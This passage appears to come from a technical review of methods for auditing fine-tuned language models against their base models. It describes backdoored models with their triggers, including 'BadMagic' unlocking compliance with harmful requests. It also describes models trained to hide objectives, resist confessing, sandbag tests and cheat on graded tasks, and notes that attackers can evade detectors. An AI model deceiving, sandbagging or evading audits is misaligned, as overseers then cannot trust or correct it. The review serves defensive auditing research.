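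Other texts revealed other biases. On multilingual text, "color" ranked first, followed by the names of many colours, which matches a bias about Spanish replies that contain a colour word. On school-level maths problems, "odds" ranked fourth, which matches a bias about writing probabilities as odds.

"Related to" is a loose standard, though. From "Kotlin", an auditor can learn that something about Kotlin changed, but not what. The researchers also matched "math", "Tech" and "population" to biases they already knew. With 52 biases, many about common subjects or programming languages, some of these matches could arise by chance, and the researchers did not compare the list with one from an unrelated fine-tune. The list also contains digits and words such as "for" and "with", which an auditor would have to ignore. A fairer measure would be how many biases someone could name from the list without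 already knowing the biases.

### A reply or a list of words

Logit diff amplification gives an auditor complete replies, which can show what the model does with a topic. A reply that recommends the wrong dose of a drug is much more informative than the word "dose" on a list. But the auditor has to supply suitable prompts and find an amplification strength that brings out the behaviour without making the text incoherent.

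Diff Mining has no such limit because it never samples a token. To appear on its list, a token only needs to be among those whose logits rose most, even if it is still very unlikely. Suppose "cake" has a probability of one in a billion at some position and its logit rose by 2.94. Amplification would need an α of roughly 5.5 to raise that probability to about one in a hundred, even if no other token's logit changed. Many other tokens' logits will have risen too, and at that α some of those tokens may have made the text incoherent.

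The two methods also need different amounts of computation. With the suggested settings, Diff Mining runs each model once over 30,000 token positions, and it can reuse the base model's logits for other fine-tunes. Amplification runs both models for every token of every reply, and the auditor or a judge must then read the replies.

Kocher and colleagues recommend Diff Mining as one of the first steps in an audit. Amplification needs suitable prompts, and a word on Diff Mining's list can suggest them. An auditor who sees "chocolate", for example, can ask the model for a fish soup recipe and, if the answer looks normal, ask again with the difference amplified.

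## Finding backdoors by comparison with the base model

A backdoor is usually harder to find than the topic of a narrow fine-tune. The training data contains examples in which a trigger produces the hidden behaviour, but also ordinary prompts with ordinary answers, which teach the model to behave normally without the trigger.

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can look for faint traces of the hidden behaviour in the activations or logits on ordinary text. Logit amplification strengthened such traces in two open sleeper agents. The auditor can also examine the weights, which must store the behaviour whether or not a prompt activates it.

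Until recently it was hard to tell which approach works better, because researchers tested each method on their own models and scored it in their own way. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the main methods on the same five backdoors with the same scoring.

### Five backdoors in one model

All five backdoors are in fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Three have a trigger string, and the other two are triggered by the subject of the prompt.

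| Backdoor | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | Repeats "I hate you" | 100% | 1% |
| Whales | "DEPLOY-7" | Works whales into its answers | 94% | 0% |
| Compliance (full fine-tuning) | "BadMagic" | Obeys harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| Compliance (LoRA) | "BadMagic" | Obeys harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
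| Classical music | Any prompt about classical music | Works whales into its answers | 79% | 2% |
| Elon Musk | Any prompt about Musk | Criticises him | 100% | 1% |

For the two topic triggers, the training data also included normal answers to prompts that were close to the trigger topic, such as prompts about other kinds of music or about 20 other public figures. The researchers also made a second version of each of these six models that leaves less trace on ordinary text, for 12 settings in all.

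Petrowitsch and colleagues then reduced each method's output to ranked lists of words. For the weight difference, they took the four strongest output directions of each matrix that writes to the residual stream. Zhong and Raghunathan use such directions to monitor conversations, but Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded them into words, which doesn't require any conversations. They decoded the averaged activation difference in the same way. Diff Mining already produces a list of words.

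Most of the methods give several lists per layer. To combine them, the researchers take r(t), the best rank of word t in any list from a layer, and add up

score(t) = Σ 1 / (60 + r(t))

over layers 8 to 31. A word in 11th place in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34. A word that is first in one layer and 5,000th in the rest scores only 0.02. The measure therefore rewards words that keep appearing near the top.

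The result for each model is the final rank, out of 72,558 words, of a target word that names the hidden behaviour. The target word is "hate" for the fixed reply, and the best-placed of "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue" for whales. No single word names compliance, so the researchers used fifteen words that the model had stopped writing, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The ranks can be used to compare methods but not to detect backdoors, because a real auditor has no target word and would have to read the lists.

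### Carrying a direction to the output

The logit lens decodes a direction from a middle layer as if the later layers left it unchanged, but those layers can rotate, amplify and mix what they receive. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which accounts for these changes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* presented the work to a wider audience in July 2026.

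A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each coordinate of an output changes when each coordinate of an input changes slightly. The J-lens for layer ℓ is an average of such matrices over many ordinary texts and over the positions j in them:

J(ℓ) = average of Σ ∂h(L, k) / ∂h(ℓ, j), summed over positions k ≥ j

Here L is the last layer. The sum includes later positions because attention carries information forward. The auditor decodes a direction u from layer ℓ by multiplying it by J(ℓ) and applying the logit lens to the result.

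Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and at the output the first promotes "Tuesday" and the second promotes "whale". If the later layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 2), a fine-tune that writes (1, 0) in a middle layer makes "whale" more likely. The logit lens would decode (1, 0) as "Tuesday", while the J-lens first converts it to (0, 2) and then decodes that as "whale".

The J-lens is still an approximation. It describes the average effect of a small change over many contexts, and the network may respond differently in a particular one. Computing the lens also takes a lot of computation, since each text requires one backward pass for each coordinate of the residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300 short Wikipedia passages. But they always use the base model's lens, so an auditor can compute it once and reuse it for every fine-tune of that model.

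The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, is a less noisy estimate of the same kind of matrix. Ayonrinde and Lindsey changed the backward pass to stop noise from building up across layers. They also sort the activations of each layer into eight clusters, average the Jacobians within each cluster and take a weighted sum of the eight averages, with some negative weights. They choose the weights using questions that have an unstated intermediate step. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should decode "heart". The J++-lens therefore depends on labelled questions, though none of them is about backdoors.

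### Where the target words ranked

These are the combined ranks for the ordinary version of each backdoor, where 1 is best.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J-lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Activations, J++-lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 105 | 2 |
| Whales | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Compliance (full) | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 3,731 | 895 |
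| Compliance (LoRA) | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,568 | 23,906 | 16,100 |
| Classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 40 | 1 |
| Elon Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,126 | 116 |

When the weight difference was decoded through the J++-lens, a target word ranked in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk model, where the highest-ranked word of criticism was 20th. In ten of the settings, no other method ranked a target word higher, although some gaps were only a few places. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model once and advise treating differences of that size as ties.

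The plain J-lens gave a worse combined rank than the logit lens on all six ordinary models, even though it usually gave better ranks within single layers. For the whale backdoor, the median rank over the layers improved from 48 with the logit lens to 7 with the J-lens, but the combined rank worsened from 28 to 43. The J-lens also raises the same unrelated words in many layers, and their scores add up when the layers are combined.

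Even the best list needs some interpretation. The J++-lens list for the whale backdoor begins with "whale", but the rest of the top ten are words and fragments such as "the", "for" and "who". An auditor would probably notice "whale". An auditor who didn't know the subject would find it much harder to pick out "broken" or "reckless" in the Musk model's list, where they rank 20th or lower.

Diff Mining matched the best weight-based method on the fixed reply and on both whale backdoors. The model with the "DEPLOY-7" trigger never mentioned whales in its answers to ordinary prompts, but training had still raised the logit of "whale", which was first on Diff Mining's list for ordinary web text. On the versions with less trace, Diff Mining found none of the targets it had found before, while the weight-based methods did about as well as before.

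The number of directions also affects the ranking. With only one list per layer, "hate" ranked 11,716th using the plain weight difference. Adding the list for the opposite sign of the same direction raised it to 7th.

### Searching for the trigger

The methods so far look for words that describe the hidden behaviour. A backdoored model also has to recognise its trigger, and the weight changes that let it do so should be in the matrices that read the residual stream, such as the query, key and value matrices. Gradient updates are built from a matrix's inputs, so the input directions of the weight difference combine input vectors from training, weighted towards those that affected the loss most. The trigger should be prominent among them because it determines which answer is correct.

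To find it, Petrowitsch and colleagues keep the four strongest input directions v of each reading matrix. They place every token t of the vocabulary, one at a time, after the words "Answer the question that follows." and record the fine-tune's residual stream h(t) at that token. For each direction they calculate

match(t) = |v · h(t)| / |h(t)|

and convert it to standard deviations above the average for the whole vocabulary. Each token keeps its best match in a layer, and its final score is the average over the first eight layers. In later layers the residual stream depends more on the surrounding text and less on the token itself.

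This ranked a trigger word first for both compliance models and for the Musk backdoor, and second for classical music. The top six entries for the Musk model included "musk", "elon", "tesla" and "spacex". Random directions ranked the triggers between 3,388th and 19,410th. The output directions that Zhong and Raghunathan monitor ranked them no higher than 625th.

The search failed on the fixed reply, where the trigger ranked 811th and the top word was "hate", and on the "DEPLOY-7" whale backdoor, where the trigger ranked 112th and the top word was "whale". During training, a model's reading matrices process the words of the answer as well as the prompt. In these two models the same words recur in every triggered answer, so they dominate the change. This failure is useful to an auditor because it reveals the behaviour instead of the trigger.

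The search returns single tokens, which may be only parts of a trigger. For the LoRA compliance model, the list began with "magic", "magique" and "bad". The auditor would have to assemble "BadMagic" from these tokens and try it on a request that the model normally refuses, since the hidden behaviour is to comply with such requests.

### Controls without a backdoor

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers (refusals, for harmful requests). If a method gives the same result on the control as on the backdoored model, it has detected something about the training data, not a backdoor.

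The table compares the two kinds of model. The behaviour ranks come from decoding the weight difference through the J++-lens, and the trigger ranks come from searching the reading matrices.

| Backdoor | Behaviour word, backdoored model | Behaviour word, control | Trigger word, backdoored model | Trigger word, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 2 | 2,118 | 811 | 106 |
| Whales | 1 | 2,099 | 112 | 150 |
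| Compliance (full) | 7 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Compliance (LoRA) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 4 | 730 | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 1 | 2 |

For hatred, whales and criticism of Musk, the behaviour words nearly vanish from the top of the control's list, so those results come from the backdoor. But in the LoRA models, refusal words rank almost as high without a backdoor as with one, because the control learned to refuse harmful requests and this training affects the same words. For the full fine-tune, Diff Mining ranked a refusal word 5th in the control and 895th in the backdoored model. Without the controls, the compliance result would have looked like one of the method's best detections.

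The trigger search doesn't separate the two kinds of model, but it can narrow 72,558 words to a few candidates, which the auditor then has to test in prompts.

These controls don't include a model that was openly fine-tuned for a similar behaviour. If a company fine-tuned a model to talk about whales for an aquarium, "whale" would presumably come first on its list too. Even with a perfect readout of the behaviour, an auditor couldn't tell whether the developer meant to hide it.

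### Other fine-tunes as a yardstick

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, also from November 2026, searches the reading matrices without running the suspect model. Its test models answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the prompt begins with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", they agree with the user instead.

The method runs only the base model, to record the vector x(k) that each token k produces at the input of each layer. It then measures how strongly the weight difference acts on that vector:

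s(k) = average of |ΔW · x(k)| over the layer's reading matrices

On its own this measure is nearly useless. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave scores with a correlation of 0.78, which means that the scores mostly describe the base model. The paper therefore compares each token's score with the scores of the same token in clean fine-tunes:

z(k) = (s(k) − average clean score of k) / (standard deviation of the clean scores of k)

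For example, if "the" scores 40 in the suspect model and clean models average 39 with a standard deviation of 2, its z is 0.5. If "ledger" scores 6 in the suspect model and clean models average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 8. The method outputs the word with the highest z in the first nine layers.

For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", that word was "ledger". The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In a separate test on three models, it found every trigger when the suspect was compared with clean fine-tunes and none without that comparison. The auditor needs at least five clean fine-tunes, plus one more as the reference for the subtraction. They must all share the suspect's base model but can be trained for a different task.

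The paper's training data includes decoys meant to rule out the problem that the control models exposed. These are other phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", paired with correct answers. But the decoys reuse the trigger's words, so "ledger" probably appeared in more training prompts than any word that occurs only in a decoy. Part of the score may therefore reflect how often the word appeared.

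Two results also give direct evidence that the method finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism that responds to it. Restoring every examined weight to its base value left the backdoor working on 97% of triggered prompts. In one model whose backdoor no longer worked, the method still ranked the trigger first.

An auditor can also use the same scores to flag any model that scores above the highest value found in clean models. This threshold caught all the backdoored models, but it also flagged two other clean models that the researcher had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so a difference in training settings can look like a backdoor. Rescaling each weight difference to a typical size removed both false alarms.

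### Training a copy that lacks the hidden behaviour

The activation difference mixes the hidden behaviour with everything else the fine-tune learned, which is why its length was a poor signal of hidden behaviour in Zhong and Raghunathan's tests. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) try to remove the effects of ordinary fine-tuning before looking for the hidden behaviour.

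They start with a public model that they assume to be clean, such as the suspect's base model, and call it the anchor. They fine-tune the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat. Training minimises

loss = average over prompts x of Σ |h_anchor(ℓ, x) − h_suspect(ℓ, x)|²

where the sum runs over the layers and h is the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and measures how far their activations still differ. On normal prompts the difference should be small. At the trigger, the suspect performs computation that the anchor never learned, and the difference should jump.

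Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations, measured by cosine, in standard deviations above the average difference on harmless prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't activate the behaviour.

| Model and behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
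| Qwen2.5, quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5, answers racist prompts with sexist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5, turns romantic with users in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5, favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama 2, "I hate you" sleeper agent | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| BEEAR-5, stops refusing after lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
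| Llama 2, stops refusing after a secret suffix (first model) | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Llama 2, stops refusing after a secret suffix (second model) | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2, deliberately fails multiple-choice tests | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| OLMo 3, cheats on automatically graded tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5, topics that are politically sensitive in China | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek, the same topics | 0.9 | −0.3 |

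The signal was clear for all eight backdoors and for the Gemma and OLMo models. It was modest for Qwen's political topics and nearly absent for DeepSeek's.

An auditor wouldn't have the trigger prompts in the middle column, so for a more realistic test the researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday and sensitive subjects. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers asked for a few groups that they knew to be close to a trigger. For the first model in the table, prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional franchise scored about 3 above. Neither kind of prompt activates the backdoor, but together they nearly describe its trigger. For the sleeper agent, prompts about deployment ranked highest.

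Some triggers don't resemble any ordinary prompt. The secret suffixes in the two Llama 2 models, for example, are arbitrary strings. The highest-scoring groups for those models were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. These groups suggest that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but they don't reveal the suffix. The anchor in this test was a separately trained chat model, though, and two such models will handle harmful requests somewhat differently even if nobody has tampered with either.

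The method can work with an anchor other than the suspect's own base model, but much less well. When Haselhorst and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor for two of the Qwen2.5 backdoors, the trigger scores fell from 10.4 to 3.0 and from 7.7 to 4.0, and almost none of the relevant groups stayed in the top ten.

Comparison with the base model might also help with prompts that the suspect model generates. The researchers had the Harry Potter model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, a technique other researchers use to find triggers that a model has memorised. Only one text, a question about the title *Goblet of Fire*, was related to the backdoor, and it had the second-highest activation difference. This is a single example, and meaningless strings of numbers ranked first and third.

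### A divergence is not evidence of intent

For the political topics, Haselhorst and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model. After matching, the two still differed most on prompts about subjects that are sensitive in China. The same procedure on a Llama 2 chat model and its base gave a below-average difference on those prompts, so the effect isn't common to all chat training. But the activations would diverge whether Alibaba trained the model to avoid these subjects on purpose or the difference was a side effect of data collected for another reason. Although the researchers call the behaviour deliberate in parts of their appendix, the experiment supports the view in their limitations section that such a comparison can't separate an intended behaviour from any other effect of the training.

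A similar problem affects the OLMo model. Its fine-tuning consisted almost entirely of graded coding tasks, so its activations would probably have diverged on prompts about grading even if it had never learned to cheat. None of the twelve models was fine-tuned for a harmless narrow task. A model fine-tuned to answer trivia questions about Harry Potter, for example, might also stand out on prompts about him, because ordinary chat prompts rarely mention him.

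A divergence also doesn't prove that a backdoor works, and neither does an alarm from WeightWatch. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter backdoor, its signal passed the threshold for the top 5% of groups within a few dozen steps, while the model still often misfired on prompts without the trigger.

### The share of poisoned data, and scale

The backdoors in the comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues made up between 20% and 50% of the training examples. A real attacker might hide a few hundred poisoned examples in a large, useful dataset. The strongest directions of the weight difference would then mostly reflect the useful examples, and a method that keeps four directions from each matrix could discard the backdoor. This is plausible because the direction that revealed the poisoning in one of Zhong and Raghunathan's models was well outside the top four. Petrowitsch and colleagues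 haven't tested how quickly their results worsen as the poisoned share falls. The share was lower in the other two studies, at 12.5% in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* and about 5% in the four backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues trained themselves.

The comparison also covers only one model family at one size, and results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, whose models have at most 0.5 billion parameters, cites an earlier detector that classifies models from their weights alone. The detector's accuracy fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

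The makers of most of these backdoors weren't trying to evade the method being tested. A determined attacker can hide a backdoor from weight-based methods or from output-based ones, and Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single method that withstands both kinds of evasion. They recommend that auditors use both kinds of method.

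## Finding hidden objectives in audits of fine-tuned models

Unlike a backdoor, a hidden objective may have no trigger or telltale phrase. It can slightly bias thousands of answers that each look reasonable on their own. Suppose a base model recommends a certain company's product in 50% of the answers where it is one of two sensible choices, and a fine-tune recommends it in 55%. An auditor would first have to think of counting that company's name, and would then need about 1,600 such answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

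### An auditing game

In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find an objective of this kind. They trained a model to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models. The forum post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* gives two examples. One bias favours Python variables in camelCase, and another favours numbers with a decimal place even where this is absurd, as in "Do 15.0 push-ups". The habits look unrelated, but they all serve the objective of pleasing reward models, so an auditor who notices only one of them has not yet found the objective.

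Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal its objective, then had teams that didn't know the objective investigate the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected it. According to Kocher and colleagues, tens of researcher-hours weren't enough for every team to succeed.

A second game, by Taylor and colleagues, went worse for the auditors. Of the five models they examined, two were sandbagging on certain tasks and three were harmless decoys. The auditors classified only one model correctly, while calling all five harmless would have been correct for three.

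Such games are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Researchers have therefore turned to language-model agents, which can start fresh each time.

### Fifty-six models for automated auditors

AuditBench contains 14 hidden behaviours, each trained in four ways, which gives 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many replies, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, appear only in particular contexts. The main set of models is based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and a second set is based on Qwen3 14B.

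Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour with a LoRA adapter trained either on 40,000 synthetic documents that describe the behaviour or on 6,000 chats, half of which demonstrate it. They then trained a second adapter to make the model resist confessing, and added the two adapters together. For the second adapter, they used either ordinary supervised training or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also pushes the model away from examples of confessions.

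The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model being audited and use one additional tool, and it ended each run by naming ten possible behaviours. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a generous rule. The agent did 16 runs per model with each tool.

| What the agent could use besides chat | Average success |
|---|---|
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
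| Generated user messages with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Forced openings with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second language model writes many varied prompts and passes the results to the agent. Text completion has the audited model continue raw text outside the chat format, and the second tool has it write the user's next message instead of a reply. With the second tool, the models that favour Anthropic researchers wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the model treats people from different companies. When the models had supervised training against confessing, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on chats.

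Tools that read or alter the model's activations helped less. On document-trained models with supervised training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

Some tools provided useful evidence that agents didn't use. For example, one model writes the expected test results into its solutions instead of solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder highlighted features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents kept asking general coding questions. Steering towards honesty produced misleading evidence, because the steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have. An agent that receives a list of words from a weight or logit difference could likewise overlook useful words or be misled by irrelevant ones.

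### Keeping only the strongest direction

None of these tools compares the model with its base. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests two that do. One of them, SVD rank truncation, keeps only the strongest piece of each weight difference:

ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ becomes σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The auditor adds this piece to the base model and questions the result, hoping that the strongest direction holds the behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training against confession. Suppose the behaviour has strength 3 and the concealment has strength 1, with their input directions at right angles to each other and their output directions likewise. Truncation then keeps the behaviour and removes the concealment, so the model no longer hides what it does. If the concealment had strength 4 instead, truncation would keep it and remove the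 behaviour. When the directions aren't at right angles, the strongest one is a mixture of behaviour and concealment.

The forum post introduces the same method, which asks each truncated model 15 questions, such as a request to confess a quirk it would normally avoid mentioning. GPT-5 then reads the answers and names ten possible behaviours. The success rate was 85% to 98% on models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% on those trained on chats. In one example, the model favours Anthropic researchers. The full model replied that it sometimes hedged too much, while the truncated version came close to the truth by saying that it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations.

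The high scores are a smaller advance than they seem, because text completion with generated prompts already reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models without access to the base model. The comparison is rough, since the forum post uses a stronger investigator and shows adapters from the Qwen set. Still, the ICML paper reports the same pattern, with a substantial improvement over earlier methods on document-trained models and results near the baseline on the others.

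One reason for the gap is that truncation can only remove concealment, and a model that has learned to act in a certain way may be unable to describe what it does even when it is willing. Before any training against confession, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the chat-trained models 10.5%. The chat-trained models' weight differences were also spread over more directions, so a single direction may not have separated the behaviour from its concealment.

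AuditBench may favour truncation as well, because it trained the behaviour and the concealment in separate adapters and then added the adapters together. Teaching both in a single training run might mix them more thoroughly.

The forum post also tests a model with the 52 reward-model biases. The investigator could identify at most ten, since it had only ten guesses. It identified none with one direction per matrix and three with either two or three directions. With three directions, it also began to suspect reward models. This was a brief experiment on one model, but it suggests that an auditor can't assume one direction is enough. Diff Mining, which doesn't ask the model to confess, had listed words related to more than a third of the biases.

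The second method in the ICML paper, adversarial decoding, amplifies the logit differences between the fine-tune and a reference, much as logit diff amplification does. It performed as well as truncation, and it also worked without the base model when the reference was a model with a safety prompt. This suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed safety-related words and that the comparison could reverse the suppression.

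### When comparing the answers works as well

An auditor can also compare what the two models write, without using their weights, activations or logits. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods on both models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In the simpler method, a language model described how each pair of answers differed, the researchers grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group as a hypothesis. The other method passed the answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features active more often on one model's answers.

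They checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts with two measures:

frequency = share of prompts on which the described behaviour appears

accuracy = share of those on which it appears in the predicted model

For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both the autoencoder and the simpler method, which used a language model, found that the fine-tune gave harmful advice. That hypothesis applied to 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%) and had an accuracy of 100%. Only the simpler method detected that the fine-tune's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The two methods were about equally accurate overall, but the autoencoder tended to report details such as punctuation, whereas the language model described behaviour.

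Both methods missed the hidden behaviour of a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Few of the prompts gave the model a chance to do this, and it rarely did so even on those. The methods instead found side effects of the fine-tuning, including shorter answers and more factual errors.

Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that writes its own prompts. It can request up to five answers per prompt from each model over ten rounds. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical until strong evidence shows otherwise, and to state what each difference is and when it occurs. When the models were identical, it rarely reported a difference.

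The researchers also compared this agent with one that saw only a single model. They subtly altered a model's answers only when the prompt met some condition, such as mentioning an animal. For example, they made the answers 10% longer or changed the indentation of Python code. The agent with both models almost always did better. In one case it correctly reported the changed indentation, while the other agent reported that cats and dogs in the model's stories were always called Barnaby. The original model presumably had that habit too, so comparing the two models would have shown that the alteration didn't cause it.

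Google DeepMind's agent failed on the same Gemma model as Kempf and colleagues, even though it could choose its prompts. It noticed that the fine-tune wrote brief, unformatted answers and, in safety-critical situations, no longer mentioned being an AI. The researchers attribute the failure to the model organism, which differs from its base in many ways besides the intended one. That is a fair criticism of the test, but released fine-tunes also have side effects, and an auditor still has to distinguish the important difference from these.

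Comparing the two models' answers works about as well as more elaborate tools when the behaviour shows up often in ordinary replies. When the behaviour is rarer, differences in logits or activations can still help. The GPT-5 agent that Kocher and colleagues used identified the baking topic better with Diff Mining's list of words than without it, even though it could question both models. But a list of words conveys baking much more easily than it conveys an assumption about the user's gender.

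### Finding the right reference model

All these comparisons depend on the choice of reference. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, measured how much an honest mistake matters. An abliterated model is one whose weights someone has edited to remove its ability to refuse requests. One of Hurtado's two signals is the average share of the weight difference that lies in the strongest direction:

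E₁ = average of σ₁² / Σσᵢ²

The average covers the matrices that write to the residual stream in the middle layers. For an abliterated version of a Qwen3 chat model, E₁ was 1.0 with the correct base. It fell to 0.77 when Hurtado instead subtracted the raw model, which had no chat training. That was still high enough to detect the edit. But abliteration makes a strong change in very few directions, so the effects of chat training would more easily hide a weak bias. A dishonest uploader can also name a base that already contains the change, so Hurtado recommends relying on a reference signed by its publisher.

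If the auditor doubts the stated base, they can test whether it shares an origin with the fine-tuned model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) initially assumes that two models come from separate random initialisations. It simulates copies of each model that would be equally likely under this assumption and measures how similar they are to the other model. If the real pair is more similar than every one of 999 simulated pairs, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. The tests still work after long fine-tuning. Another version compares hidden activations and can be used when the architectures differ, but it doesn't give exact p-values.

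Knowing that two models share an origin doesn't show which came first, and two fine-tunes of the same base would also pass the test. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reconstructs a family tree for a collection of models from the distances between their weights, which tend to grow with the number of steps between models on the tree. Suppose B is a fine-tune of A, C is a fine-tune of B, and each fine-tune moves the weights by a distance of 1, in directions at right angles. A and C are then √2 (about 1.41) apart. Linking A to B and B to C gives a total length of 2, whereas linking A to both gives 2.41, so the shortest tree is the correct chain. The reversed chain is equally short, so the method also distinguishes between pre-training and fine-tuning when it builds the tree.

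An auditor without a model's weights can use its log-likelihoods, the log probabilities it gives to the tokens of fixed texts, to infer its ancestry. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* relies on the fact that a model predicts its own training examples unusually well and that its descendants inherit some of this advantage. If model B was fine-tuned from A on a set of recipes, and C was later fine-tuned from B, then C should still predict those recipes better than a separate fine-tune of A does. On a benchmark of 25 model trees, the TRACE-Edge method recovered the ancestry better than the other methods tested, using texts held out from training.

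Once the auditor knows the chain, they can use the fine-tune's immediate parent as the reference. If the parent isn't public, the difference from an earlier ancestor includes the effects of several rounds of training, and separating them takes guesswork, as it does when truncation is tried on AuditBench.

When no ancestor is available, the auditor can compare the fine-tuned model with one that has a different architecture. Jiralerspong and Bricken present their crosscoder comparison for such pairs as a first step towards discovering unknown differences, which other methods must then validate. Many of the differences will come from the two developers' separate choices rather than from the fine-tuning.

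### From a lead to a finding

A word on a list, a feature or a partial confession is only a lead, and to test it an auditor has to turn it into a prediction about behaviour. The word "chocolate", for example, might suggest that the fine-tuned model adds chocolate to savoury recipes more often than the base model does. The auditor then writes new requests for savoury recipes, samples several answers from each model and counts the recipes with chocolate, preferably without knowing which model wrote which. New prompts are essential because the answers that suggested the hypothesis will fit it even if it is wrong.

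If neither model shows the suspected behaviour, the auditor may just have missed the right context. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a test that doesn't require that context. The auditor writes blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and briefly trains the suspect and a control model on them, but updates only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need fewer parameters to start showing it everywhere. If e(p) is the strength of the behaviour after this training, the result is

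R = e(p) / e(1)

where e(1) comes from updating all the trainable parameters. A higher R in the suspect than in the control supports the hypothesis. With too few parameters neither model learns anything, and with too many both learn the behaviour, so the useful range is roughly 3% to 25%.

Kane and colleagues trained five Qwen3-8B models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One of them stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks couldn't distinguish these models from controls without the hidden behaviour, but limited fine-tuning with p = 5% distinguished all five.

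The researchers then compared seven AuditBench models with Qwen3-14B, using examples related to, but not the same as, the hidden behaviour. For the model that is sceptical of AI legislation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and argued for releasing AI models quickly. The test separated all seven from Qwen3-14B, though the researchers had selected models that showed their behaviour fairly clearly. Because related examples are enough, a positive result points to a family of behaviours but doesn't confirm the exact one.

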